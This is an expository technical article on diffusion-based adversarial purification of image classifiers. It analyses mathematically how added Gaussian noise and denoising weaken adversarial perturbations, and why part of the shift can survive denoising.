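# How diffusion noise removes adversarial perturbations, and why part of the shift can remain

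## What are adversarial perturbations and diffusion purification?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to make a classifier get it wrong. Nearly all the research is on images, where the change is usually too faint for a person to see. Diffusion purification is a defence that adds random Gaussian noise to the incoming image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model (the type of neural network behind many image generators) before the image reaches the classifier. The aim is to remove the perturbation along with the noise, but how well this works is less settled than the first results suggested.

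### Budgets, attacks and accuracy

The classifier receives x + δ, where x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation. A large enough δ can turn any image into any other, so the problem only makes sense with a limit on the size of δ. Researchers call this limit the budget and state it using a norm, which measures the length of a vector. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

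The ℓ∞ budgets that recur throughout the literature are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. Both are for pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This is much smaller than the ℓ∞ budget allows, since changing all 3,072 colour values of an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

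An attacker who knows the network's weights (a white-box attacker) can use gradients to find δ. The simplest approach, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many small steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. Against a defence with random parts, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

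Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack, with a stated limit on the size of the perturbation. A better attack on the same classifier gives a lower robust accuracy, so any reported figure is an optimistic estimate of accuracy under the best possible attack. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran AutoAttack against an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a common image-recognition network, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.00% at a limit of 8/255.

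### Hardening the classifier or cleaning the image

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from perturbed images as well as clean ones. Its goal is a min-max problem:

min over φ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(g_φ(x + δ), y) ]

Here g_φ is the classifier with weights φ, y is the true label and L is the loss. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so engineers train on examples from one particular attack instead. The resulting network resists that attack but is often easy to fool with another. In figures that Nie and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 49.0% robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 19.2% against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, and 4.8% against StAdv, which warps the image slightly instead of altering its colour values directly.

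Purification uses a generative model to repair an image before an unchanged classifier labels it. The generative model learns what clean images look like, usually without labels. Because its training involves neither the attack nor the classifier, one purifier can work with many existing classifiers. Purification adds computation at inference time, since every image has to pass through the generative model first.

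*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) introduced purification as a family of defences. It uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that can compute how likely any given image is. The PixelCNN typically assigned adversarial images a likelihood several orders of magnitude below that of ordinary training and test images, so the method looks for a more likely image nearby. It goes through the picture row by row and colour channel by colour channel, replacing each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy against the strongest attack tested from 32% to 70%, but the attackers knew only the classifier's weights. Nie and colleagues list the method's accuracy at 9% against an attack designed for purifiers.

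Later purifiers used other generative models. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) used a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short random vector z into an image. They searched by gradient descent, from several random starting points, for the z that made G(z) as close as possible to the suspect image, then classified G(z) instead. Because the generator had learned only from clean images, they expected G(z) to lack the adversarial perturbation. They tested this on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Other groups used energy-based models, which purify an image through a long random walk, typically more than 1,000 steps, towards more probable images.

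Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, cut the walk to a few steps by using a network trained to denoise images. They first moved the image in the direction the network gave. This stopped most attacks but failed against one that estimated gradients through the whole purification procedure. To fix this, they added Gaussian noise to the image before purifying it. They reasoned that noise that is large compared with the perturbation can "screen out" the perturbation, and that it also makes the image resemble the noisy images the network was trained on.

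DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, is the standard version of diffusion purification. It replaces the earlier hand-tuned cleaning steps with the forward and reverse processes of a pre-trained diffusion model. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, later measured 46.84% with a different attack. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), published the same year as DiffPure, uses nearly the same procedure but adds a term that keeps the result close to the incoming image. *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a different objective, on the grounds that a purifier that only follows the learned direction can stop at a saddle point or at a spot where the network wrongly outputs zero.

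### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model rests on a fixed recipe for ruining images, the forward process:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

The vector ε is standard Gaussian noise, one independent draw for each colour value. The number ᾱ_t is the share of the signal's variance that remains at noise level t; it falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. In the common schedule there are 1,000 levels, and step i adds a little noise of variance β_i, which rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, with ᾱ_t the product of all the factors (1−β_i) up to t. At step 100 this gives ᾱ_t ≈ 0.90, so the image shrinks to 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. By step 300, ᾱ_t is down to about 0.4. At step 1,000 practically nothing of the image is left. (Symbols differ between papers. Nie and colleagues write α for this quantity, and in some textbooks ᾱ stands for its square root.)

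To undo the damage, a model needs the score, the gradient of the log-density of noised images. At any noisy picture the score points in the direction in which such pictures become more common fastest. It has a close tie to the noise itself. The density of noised images is a mixture of Gaussian bumps, one around each shrunken clean image √ᾱ_t·x, and differentiating its logarithm gives

score(x_t, t) = −E[ε | x_t] / √(1−ᾱ_t)

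where E[ε | x_t] is the average noise over all the pairs of clean image and noise that could have produced x_t, each pair weighted by its probability. A network ε_θ that learns to predict the added noise under a squared-error loss converges on exactly this average. Predicting noise and estimating the score are thus the same task up to a known factor, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show.

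Put that average into the forward formula, solve for x, and the result is Tweedie's formula:

E[x | x_t] = (x_t + (1−ᾱ_t)·score(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t ≈ (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

The formula estimates the clean image from a noisy one with a single evaluation of the network. It predates diffusion models, and *GEPC* (2026) credits Robbins (1956) and Efron (2011) with the version for plain additive noise. Diffusion adds the factor √ᾱ_t.

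Tweedie's formula returns an average of plausible images, though, and that average may not be a plausible image itself. For example, suppose a one-pixel image is black (−1) or white (+1) equally often. If its noised value is 0, both originals are equally likely and the formula returns 0, a grey that never occurs in the data. At high noise, the same averaging produces blur. Diffusion models therefore usually remove the noise in many small steps, making a new estimate at each, which is called the reverse process.

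It comes in a random and a deterministic form. The random form is the sampler of *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), DDPM for short:

x_{t−1} = (x_t + β_t·score(x_t, t)) / √(1−β_t) + √β_t·z

Each step moves the picture a little way along the score and then adds a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise z. The deterministic form appeared in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020), or DDIM, which sets the fresh noise to zero and keeps the same trained network. In the notation of *WaveDM* (2023), a paper on image restoration, its step is

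x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1}·x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1})·ε_θ(x_t, t)

where x̂_0 is Tweedie's estimate. The sampler guesses the clean image, then mixes the predicted noise back in at the next lower level.

Both forms have a continuous counterpart. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the number of steps go to infinity. The random process becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE), and alongside it they derived an ordinary differential equation (ODE) with no noise term:

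SDE: dx = −½β(t)·[x + 2·score(x, t)]dt + √β(t)·dw̄

ODE: dx = −½β(t)·[x + score(x, t)]dt

Time runs backwards here, so dt is negative, and dw̄ is the fresh noise. The SDE gives the score twice the weight that the ODE does and compensates by adding noise. With the exact score, both produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. But starting from a particular noisy image, the ODE always produces the same clean image, while the SDE produces a slightly different one on each run.

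### DiffPure step by step

The defender has a possibly perturbed image x + δ but does not know δ. DiffPure uses a pre-trained diffusion model and an ordinary classifier as follows.

1. Choose a purification level t*, the point at which noising stops, on a scale from 0 to 1 (t* = 0.1 is step 100 of 1,000). Draw Gaussian noise ε and compute x_{t*} = √ᾱ_{t*}·(x + δ) + √(1−ᾱ_{t*})·ε. The forward formula gives this in one go, with no need to pass through the levels in between.
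2. Run the random reverse process from t* back to 0. Nie and colleagues solve the SDE numerically in steps of 0.001, which means 100 steps at t* = 0.1. A step ten times finer barely changed the robust accuracy in their check.
3. Give the result to the classifier, whose weights stay as they were.
4. If wanted, repeat with fresh noise and combine the answers. Yoon and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over several runs and took the highest. Wang and colleagues repeated in another sense: they fed the purified image back in for a further round, so that a later round could remove what an earlier one had missed.

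Only t* needs careful setting. In their main comparisons, Nie and colleagues used 0.1 on CIFAR-10 against the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 0.075 against the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 0.15 on ImageNet. The run time grows in proportion to t*, and they acknowledge that the method is too slow for real-time use. They also note that it cannot defend against colour corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to image colours.

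Papers quote perturbation budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* scales the stored integers from 0 to 255 linearly to the range from −1 to 1, and the unit variance of ε refers to that range. Because that range is twice as wide, a budget has to be doubled before it is compared with the noise. A budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, ImageNet's 4/255 becomes 8/255, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes 1. Some tests also use 16/255 as a budget on the 0-to-1 scale, including those that Nie and colleagues ran on face photographs.

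The forward process gradually wipes out an image's local structure. Nie and colleagues reasoned that it must also wipe out a perturbation, which is small local structure too, and they proved that the distributions of clean and perturbed images draw closer as the noise grows. Wang and colleagues describe the noise as submerging the perturbation. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the forward process shrinks the largest allowed change from 0.063 to about 0.059, while the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.32, more than five times as much. Large structure, such as the outline of a ship or the blue of the sky, is harder to hide because it extends over many pixels and the noise differs randomly from pixel to pixel. The denoiser, trained only on clean images, rebuilds the fine detail around what is left.

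Both parts of this intuition need testing. The noise is added on top of δ, so it does not subtract δ. The five-to-one ratio compares the noise with the perturbation at a single colour value, whereas a classifier combines all 3,072 values.

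## What does the added noise do to a perturbation?

The forward process is linear, so a perturbation passes through it as a term of its own:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·(x + δ) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε = [√ᾱ_t·x + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε] + √ᾱ_t·δ

The square brackets hold the noisy picture that the clean image would have produced with the same draw of ε. For every draw, the noised perturbed image equals that picture plus √ᾱ_t·δ. Over many draws, the noised clean image follows a Gaussian distribution centred on √ᾱ_t·x, and the noised perturbed image follows one centred on √ᾱ_t·(x + δ). Both distributions have a standard deviation of √(1−ᾱ_t) in every colour value.

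At t* = 0.1 the forward process shrinks the picture and the shift by the same 5% or so, which leaves the shift as large in relation to the picture as before. Dividing x_t by √ᾱ_t makes this plain:

x_t / √ᾱ_t = x + δ + σ·ε, with σ = √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t)

The effective noise σ is the amount of plain Gaussian noise that would hide the unshrunken image equally well. The forward process's effect on a perturbation depends on how δ compares with σ.

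### One colour value and the whole picture

In continuous time the common 1,000-step schedule becomes a noise rate β(t) that rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20, which gives

ᾱ_t = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s)ds) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²)

At t* = 0.1 this gives ᾱ_t ≈ 0.896 and σ ≈ 0.34 on the scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the attacker can move a colour value by at most 0.18 noise standard deviations. The noise hides a change this small in any single value almost completely. Even with the largest allowed change, someone who saw one noised value and knew the two originals it could have come from would pick the right one only about 54% of the time.

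But the same person can pool all 3,072 values by dividing the noised image by √ᾱ_t, subtracting x, multiplying each remaining value by the matching value of δ, and adding up the products. On average, the sum is zero for a clean image and ‖δ‖², the squared Euclidean length of δ, for a perturbed one. Its standard deviation is σ‖δ‖ in both cases, so the two averages are ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations apart. Pooling helps because each colour value in a perturbed image adds a tiny positive amount on average, while the random errors partly cancel.

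No other test does better. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal hypothesis tests, to two Gaussians with equal spread centred on x and x + δ. The optimal test compares the two densities at the observed point, and for these Gaussians the result depends only on the sum just described.

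Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured perturbations with ℓ2 lengths between 1.08 and 1.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, depending on the sampler in the purifier. The budget allows lengths up to 1.74, but PGD does not push every colour value to its limit. On the −1 to 1 scale, the lower figure doubles to about 2.15, which is about 6.3 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.34. The perturbation shifts each colour value by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but it shifts the picture as a whole by about 6.3.

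Two standard measures express how far apart this leaves the noised images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. For two Gaussians of equal spread it is half the squared distance in standard deviations:

KL = ‖δ‖² / (2σ²) = ᾱ_t·‖δ‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t))

With the measured perturbation, the KL divergence is about 20 nats, or a typical density ratio of about 500 million to one. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For Gaussians with the same covariance, it exactly equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls within ±‖δ‖/(2σ) (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018, *The total variation distance between high-dimensional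 Gaussians*). At t* = 0.1, this is 0.998.

The same arithmetic for higher purification levels, with the perturbation length held at 1.08:

| t* | ᾱ | Effective noise σ | Shift of the whole picture, in noise standard deviations | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Best possible guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.896 | 0.34 | 6.3 | 20 | 0.998 | 99.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.788 | 0.52 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 0.96 | 98% |
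| 0.20 | 0.658 | 0.72 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 93% |
| 0.30 | 0.396 | 1.23 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 81% |
| 0.35 | 0.285 | 1.58 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.079 | 3.41 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 62% |

The last column applies to an observer who knows x and δ and must decide whether a noised image started from x or from x + δ, when both are equally likely beforehand. At t* = 0.1, this observer errs about once in 1,300 tries. The two distributions overlap by half only near t* = 0.35, far above the level DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10. By then the image has lost almost half its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.85.

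Other common settings give similar results. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 with t* = 0.075 gives a shift of 3.9 standard deviations and a best guess that is right 97% of the time. On ImageNet, the budget per colour value is half as large and the noise is stronger (σ ≈ 0.52 at t* = 0.15), so each value moves by only 0.06 standard deviations. But a 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation that used the full budget in every one would be 23 standard deviations long.

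Total variation also determines how often the noised clean image and the noised perturbed image can be identical. Devroye and colleagues recall that draws from two distributions can be paired so that they are identical with probability one minus the total variation, and that no pairing does better. At t* = 0.1, the best pairing makes the two noised images coincide in about 0.15% of cases, and in the rest some trace of δ remains. At t* = 0.35 they could coincide half the time. Devroye and colleagues also recall that applying the same function to both variables cannot increase the total variation between them. A denoiser followed by a classifier is such a function, so total variation caps how much a perturbation can change the probability of any label. At t* = 0.1 the cap is 0.998, which constrains almost nothing. The certified radii in a later section rest on the same kind of argument.

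### The theorem that divergence never grows

The idea that noise removes perturbations has a theorem behind it, Theorem 3.1 of Nie and colleagues. They compare two whole populations: p, the distribution of clean images, and q, the distribution of adversarial ones. Both pass through the same forward process and become p_t and q_t. The theorem states that

∂KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t and q_t are the same. More noise always brings the populations closer together.

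The proof follows the two densities through time. An equation from physics, the Fokker–Planck equation, describes how a density changes when every point drifts and diffuses. Nie and colleagues put it into the time derivative of the KL divergence and integrate by parts, on the assumption that the densities are smooth and fall off quickly at the edges. The drift term, which shrinks the images, is the same for both populations and drops out. What remains is

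∂KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t = −½β(t)·E‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖²

with the average taken over p_t. The quantity under the average is the squared difference between the scores of the two populations, and a square cannot be negative. Shrinking the images therefore does nothing to bring the populations together. All of the decrease comes from the noise, and it lasts for as long as the two scores disagree anywhere.

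The single-image case provides a check on the identity. Let one population contain only the picture x and the other only x + δ. After noising, their scores differ by the constant vector √ᾱ_t·δ/(1−ᾱ_t), so the identity says that the divergence changes at a rate of −½β(t)·ᾱ_t‖δ‖²/(1−ᾱ_t)². Differentiating the divergence, ᾱ_t‖δ‖²/(2(1−ᾱ_t)), directly gives the same expression. The divergence between two distinct pictures is infinite before any noise is added. The forward process lowers it, as the theorem requires, but at t* = 0.1 it is still 20 nats, and the two pictures remain almost perfectly distinguishable.

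Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, a purifier that repeats short rounds of noising and denoising, proved a version for the discrete steps of DDPM. Theirs needs no differential equations. They write the KL divergence between the joint distributions of two successive noise levels, x_t and x_{t+1}, in two ways:

KL(joint) = KL at level t + KL between the forward steps

KL(joint) = KL at level t+1 + KL between the backward steps

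The forward step is the same recipe for both populations, so the divergence between the forward steps is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

KL at level t = KL at level t+1 + KL between the backward steps

and since a KL divergence is never negative, the divergence at level t+1 cannot exceed the one at level t. The proof also accounts for the lost divergence exactly. Whatever disappears from the comparison of noised images in a step is the amount by which the ideal way of undoing that step differs between clean and adversarial images. A purifier undoes every step as if the image had been clean.

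Nie and colleagues take their theorem to imply that noise will "wash out" the perturbations, and later work has often made the claim more strongly. The purifier *NADD* (2026) is still based on the idea that noise serves to "dilute and eliminate" any perturbation in the image. It is fair to say that noise dilutes the perturbation, but for several reasons the theorem does not imply that noise eliminates it.

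### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem contains no rate. Nie and colleagues infer from it that some level t* must exist at which the divergence falls below any chosen threshold, but a quantity can fall for ever without coming near zero. An explicit bound fills this gap. Pair every clean image with its own adversarial version. The noised clean population is then a mixture of Gaussians centred on the points √ᾱ_t·x, and the noised adversarial population is a mixture, with the same weights, of Gaussians centred on the points √ᾱ_t·(x + δ). The KL divergence is jointly convex, which means that the divergence between two such mixtures is at most the average divergence between the paired components. Each pair contributes ᾱ_t‖δ‖²/(2(1−ᾱ_t)), so

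KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ ᾱ_t·E‖δ‖² / (2(1−ᾱ_t))

*Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* (2022), a paper on learning theory, gives the same inequality with the same proof. There, the noise smooths the distribution of a model's learned parameters. The bound holds for any pairing, so one can use the pairing with the smallest average squared distance.

If the measured CIFAR-10 perturbations are all treated as having length 1.08, the KL bound falls to 1 nat at t* ≈ 0.34, to 0.1 nats at t* ≈ 0.56, and to about 0.0001 nats at t = 1. So the noise level that Nie and colleagues infer exists for any practical threshold. At t* = 0.1, however, the bound is 20 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to at most √(20/2) ≈ 3.2, which is no help because total variation can never exceed 1. The inequality is informative only when the KL bound is below 2 nats, which for these perturbations means t*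 above 0.27.

The true divergence between the populations may be far below the bound. Suppose, for illustration, that the clean images formed a Gaussian cloud and that an attacker added the same δ to all of them. Working this out gives

KL = ‖δ‖² / (2(v + σ²))

where v is the variance of the clean images along the direction of δ. If images hardly vary in that direction, v is close to zero and the bound is exact, at 20 nats. With v = 10 the divergence would be only 0.23 nats, because the shifted pictures would look like other clean pictures. The looseness therefore depends on whether a perturbation points in an on-manifold direction, in which natural images vary a lot, or in an off-manifold direction, in which they hardly vary. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural images, so nobody can compute the true figure.

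Nor could a better proof of the theorem supply a universal rate. Klartag and Ordentlich (2024), in *The strong data processing inequality under the heat flow*, studied how quickly added Gaussian noise of variance s brings two distributions together. They fix one distribution, here the clean one, and ask what fraction of the original KL divergence can survive in the worst case over all possible rivals. Their answer lies between two limits:

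1 − (smallest possible denoising error)/(total variance) ≤ worst-case fraction ≤ 1/(1 + s/C)

The denoising error is the mean squared error of the best possible estimate of the clean image from the noisy one. C, the log-Sobolev constant of the clean distribution, is small for a compact cloud and infinite for a distribution made of separate pieces with empty space between them. When C is infinite, the upper limit is 1, which does not guarantee any contraction.

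The best denoiser is at least as good as one that only pulls every noisy value towards its average, so the lower limit is at least 1/(1 + s/P), where P is the average variance of a colour value. CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of around 0.5 on the −1 to 1 scale, so P ≈ 0.25. At t* = 0.1 the added variance is s = σ² ≈ 0.116, so some rival population keeps at least about 68% of its divergence. This is not an estimate for real attacks, because the rivals include populations that no attacker with a small budget could produce. But it shows that noise at this level is not guaranteed to remove most of the difference between two populations.

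The divergence also compares populations, whereas a defender has one image to classify. Zollicoffer and colleagues say that their theorem covers removal at the level of distributions, and they analyse single images separately, as Nie and colleagues do in a second theorem that bears on the choice of t*. The populations also carry no labels. Suppose an attacker could turn every cat picture into a typical dog picture and every dog picture into a typical cat picture, in equal numbers. The population would be unchanged and the divergence would be zero at every noise level, yet a perfect classifier would get every label wrong. No attacker can do this to whole pictures with a budget of 8/255, but the example shows that "washed out" can mean two different things: that the adversarial images look like clean images, or that each one still looks like itself. A small divergence would imply something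 about accuracy only if the populations were compared class by class, clean cats with attacked cats.

Liu and Wei tested the link between distance and robustness on real purifiers. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score of how similar two sets of images are in the features of a trained network, between purified adversarial images and clean ones. Purification lowered the distance, as one would expect from the theorem, but they found no consistently monotonic relation between that distance and robust accuracy across several purification methods and noise levels. This does not contradict the theorem, because the Fréchet distance is not a KL divergence and they measured it after denoising. It does count against using the theorem to explain why one purifier is more robust than another.

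Both proofs assume that the noise is independent of the image it is added to. An attacker who knows the draw of ε in advance can violate this assumption by choosing δ to suit it. For that attacker, the noise is a fixed, known offset, so the Gaussian analysis no longer applies. Fixed-noise tests allow this because the purifier uses the same random draws during the attack and the evaluation.

### How noise can help when the shift survives

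The 99.9% figure belongs to an observer who knows both x and δ. The purifier gets neither, and the difference is large.

An observer who knows x but not the direction of a possible perturbation cannot compute the sum of products, because it depends on δ. The observer can instead subtract x and check whether the remainder is longer than noise alone should be. The squared length of pure noise, in units of σ², has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of 78. The perturbation adds 6.3² ≈ 40 to the mean, about half a standard deviation. If perturbed and unperturbed inputs are equally likely, this test is right roughly 60% of the time.

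A chi-square test is powerful only when the squared length of the shift is large compared with σ²√n, as *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017) explains. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so σ²√n is about 55σ², while the squared length of the measured perturbation is about 40σ². More sophisticated tests do not help much. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) gives the general rule, due to the statisticians Ingster and Suslina, that the shortest detectable shift in the least favourable direction grows as σ times the fourth root of the dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is about 7.4σ, up to a constant factor, and the measured perturbation is 6.3σ long. A shift that would be easy to detect if its direction were known is therefore only borderline detectable when the direction is unknown.

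The purifier does not have x, so it has to estimate it from the noisy picture, using what the diffusion model learned from clean images. Noise leaves the shift in place but weakens the evidence for it, as an idealised case with only two candidate originals, x and x + δ, shows. Without noise, the purifier's input is x + δ itself, and no amount of prior knowledge can make x the better match. With noise at t* = 0.1, the noisy picture is still about 500 million times as likely to have come from x + δ as from x, a difference of 20 nats, before taking into account how common each kind of picture is. If pictures like x are more than 500 million times as common among clean images as pictures like x + δ, an ideal denoiser will still favour x. At t* = 0.2 the difference is only 4.5 nats, and pictures like x need to be just 90 times as common.

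Noise can also weaken an attack without a denoiser. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) compares a diffusion purifier for speech with a version that only adds the noise. Both were tested under a 50-step gradient attack on the task of checking whether a recording belongs to a given speaker. Their error rates were close, so the noising stage alone provided most of the robustness. This result covers one attack on one audio task and may not carry over to images. Nie and colleagues hold that a noised image "cannot be directly classified" because the leftover noise interferes.

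Noise has the same effect on a perturbation and a real image detail of the same size. For a real detail with an ℓ2 length of 1.08, such as a faint texture on a bird's wing, the distributions of noised images with and without it are also 6.3 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to 20 nats. Any separation between the detail and the perturbation therefore has to come from the denoiser.

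## Why can a shift remain after denoising?

When denoising starts, the noised image still contains the perturbation as the term √ᾱ·δ. Here and below, ᾱ without a subscript is the value at the purification level t*. Whether the perturbation reaches the classifier depends on how the noise predictor ε_θ responds to this term. The response is easiest to analyze for a denoiser that evaluates ε_θ once and applies Tweedie's formula.

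### The perturbation in a single denoising step

Tweedie's formula subtracts the predicted noise from x_t and undoes the shrinking of the picture. For an attacked image, x_t = √ᾱ·(x + δ) + √(1−ᾱ)·ε, and putting this into the formula gives

x̂₀ = x + δ + √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ)·(ε − ε_θ(x_t, t))

*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which proposes retraining the diffusion model on attacked images, shows that a one-step DDIM sampler outputs the attacked image plus a correction. The correction is the drawn noise minus the predicted noise, multiplied by the effective noise level σ.

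The identity also gives the exact condition for a perfect repair. The output equals x only if

ε_θ(x_t, t) = ε + √(ᾱ/(1−ᾱ))·δ

To remove the perturbation δ completely, the noise predictor must output the noise that the purifier drew plus δ, rescaled as if it were more noise. At t* = 0.1, the scaling factor is about 2.9. If an attack moves a colour value by 8/255, the predictor's output for that value must therefore include an extra 0.18 with the right sign, while the drawn noise has a standard deviation of 1.

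The network isn't trained to remove the perturbation, because the loss rewards it for returning ε. If it predicted ε perfectly on an attacked image, the bracket in the identity would be zero and the output would be x + δ, the attacked image itself. Zollicoffer and colleagues write the reconstruction error of DDPM in the same way, with the attacked image in place of the original. A diffusion model removes a perturbation only because it cannot recover the drawn noise exactly. Its estimate relies on what clean images look like, and δ may or may not be consistent with that.

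Even without an attack, x̂₀ differs from x, because the guess at the noise is never perfect. To isolate the effect of the attack, run the purifier twice with the same ε, once on x and once on x + δ, and subtract. If x_t now stands for the noised clean image, the difference is

residual shift = δ − σ·[ε_θ(x_t + √ᾱ·δ, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)]

The shift that remains after denoising is called the residual shift, or residual bias. It is zero when the perturbation δ changes the predicted noise by exactly δ/σ, and it equals δ when the predicted noise does not change.

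A single denoising step simplifies the algebra, and it can also be about as robust as many steps. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and t* = 0.1, Li, Sun and colleagues measured 41.41% robust accuracy for a purifier with one DDIM step and 41.21% for one with 100.

### What an ideal denoiser keeps

A perfectly trained network returns the probability-weighted average of the clean images that could have produced x_t, and Bayes' rule determines how that average reacts to a perturbation. The probability of a clean image x₀, given x_t, is proportional to

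p(x₀)·exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ·x₀‖² / (2(1−ᾱ)))

Now add √ᾱ·δ to x_t and expand the square. Most of the new terms are the same for every x₀ and cancel when the probabilities are made to add up to one. A single term depends on x₀, and it multiplies the old probability by

exp(ᾱ·⟨δ, x₀⟩ / (1−ᾱ))

where ⟨δ, x₀⟩ is the sum of products of matching colour values. So the perturbation acts on an ideal denoiser in just one way: it raises the weight of clean images that resemble δ and lowers the weight of those that resemble its negative. If all the plausible clean images have the same sum of products with δ, every weight changes by the same factor, the average stays where it was, and the perturbation disappears completely. If the plausible images differ along δ, the average moves.

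Differentiating the weighted average gives the size of the move. For a small δ,

residual shift ≈ (ᾱ/(1−ᾱ))·Cov[x₀ | x_t]·δ

Cov[x₀ | x_t] is the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one. It describes how much the plausible clean images still differ in each direction. The part of the perturbation δ that remains after denoising lies along the directions in which the clean image is still uncertain.

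The step from derivative to covariance is the second-order Tweedie formula, which several groups have used for other purposes. Meng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising*, stated a version of it to measure how uncertain a denoised image is. Manor and Michaeli (2023), in *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, give it for plain additive noise, where the covariance is σ² times the Jacobian of the ideal denoiser (the matrix of derivatives of each output value with respect to each input value). *DUO* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives the version with a shrunken signal. In the notation used here, the derivative of the average with respect to x_t is √ᾱ/(1−ᾱ) times the covariance, and multiplying it by the shift √ᾱ·δ produces the formula above.

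*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) concludes that the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser has only real, non-negative eigenvalues, because it is a covariance matrix divided by σ², and covariance matrices are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Along each eigenvector, the denoiser multiplies the perturbation by the remaining variance of x₀ divided by σ², so it can shrink the perturbation to nothing but cannot reverse it. The multiplier reaches 1 when the remaining variance equals σ², which happens when knowledge of natural images adds nothing to the noisy observation. It can also exceed 1, in which case the denoiser amplifies the perturbation.

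The same multiplier has a second form in terms of the density of noised images:

multiplier = 1 + (1−ᾱ)·c

where c is the second derivative of the log-density at x_t in the chosen direction. On a sharp ridge of the density, c is strongly negative across the ridge and the multiplier is close to 0. Along the ridge the density is nearly flat, c is near 0, and the denoiser lets the shift through. In a valley between two peaks c is positive, and the denoiser enlarges the shift.

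Averaged over all 3,072 directions, the multiplier equals the denoiser's mean squared error per colour value on this image, divided by σ². A denoiser that removes 95% of the noise variance therefore keeps, on average, only 5% of a perturbation in a random direction. The idea that denoising removes a perturbation along with the noise is sound in this average sense. It fails when an attacker picks the direction, because the multipliers for individual directions can range from zero to above one.

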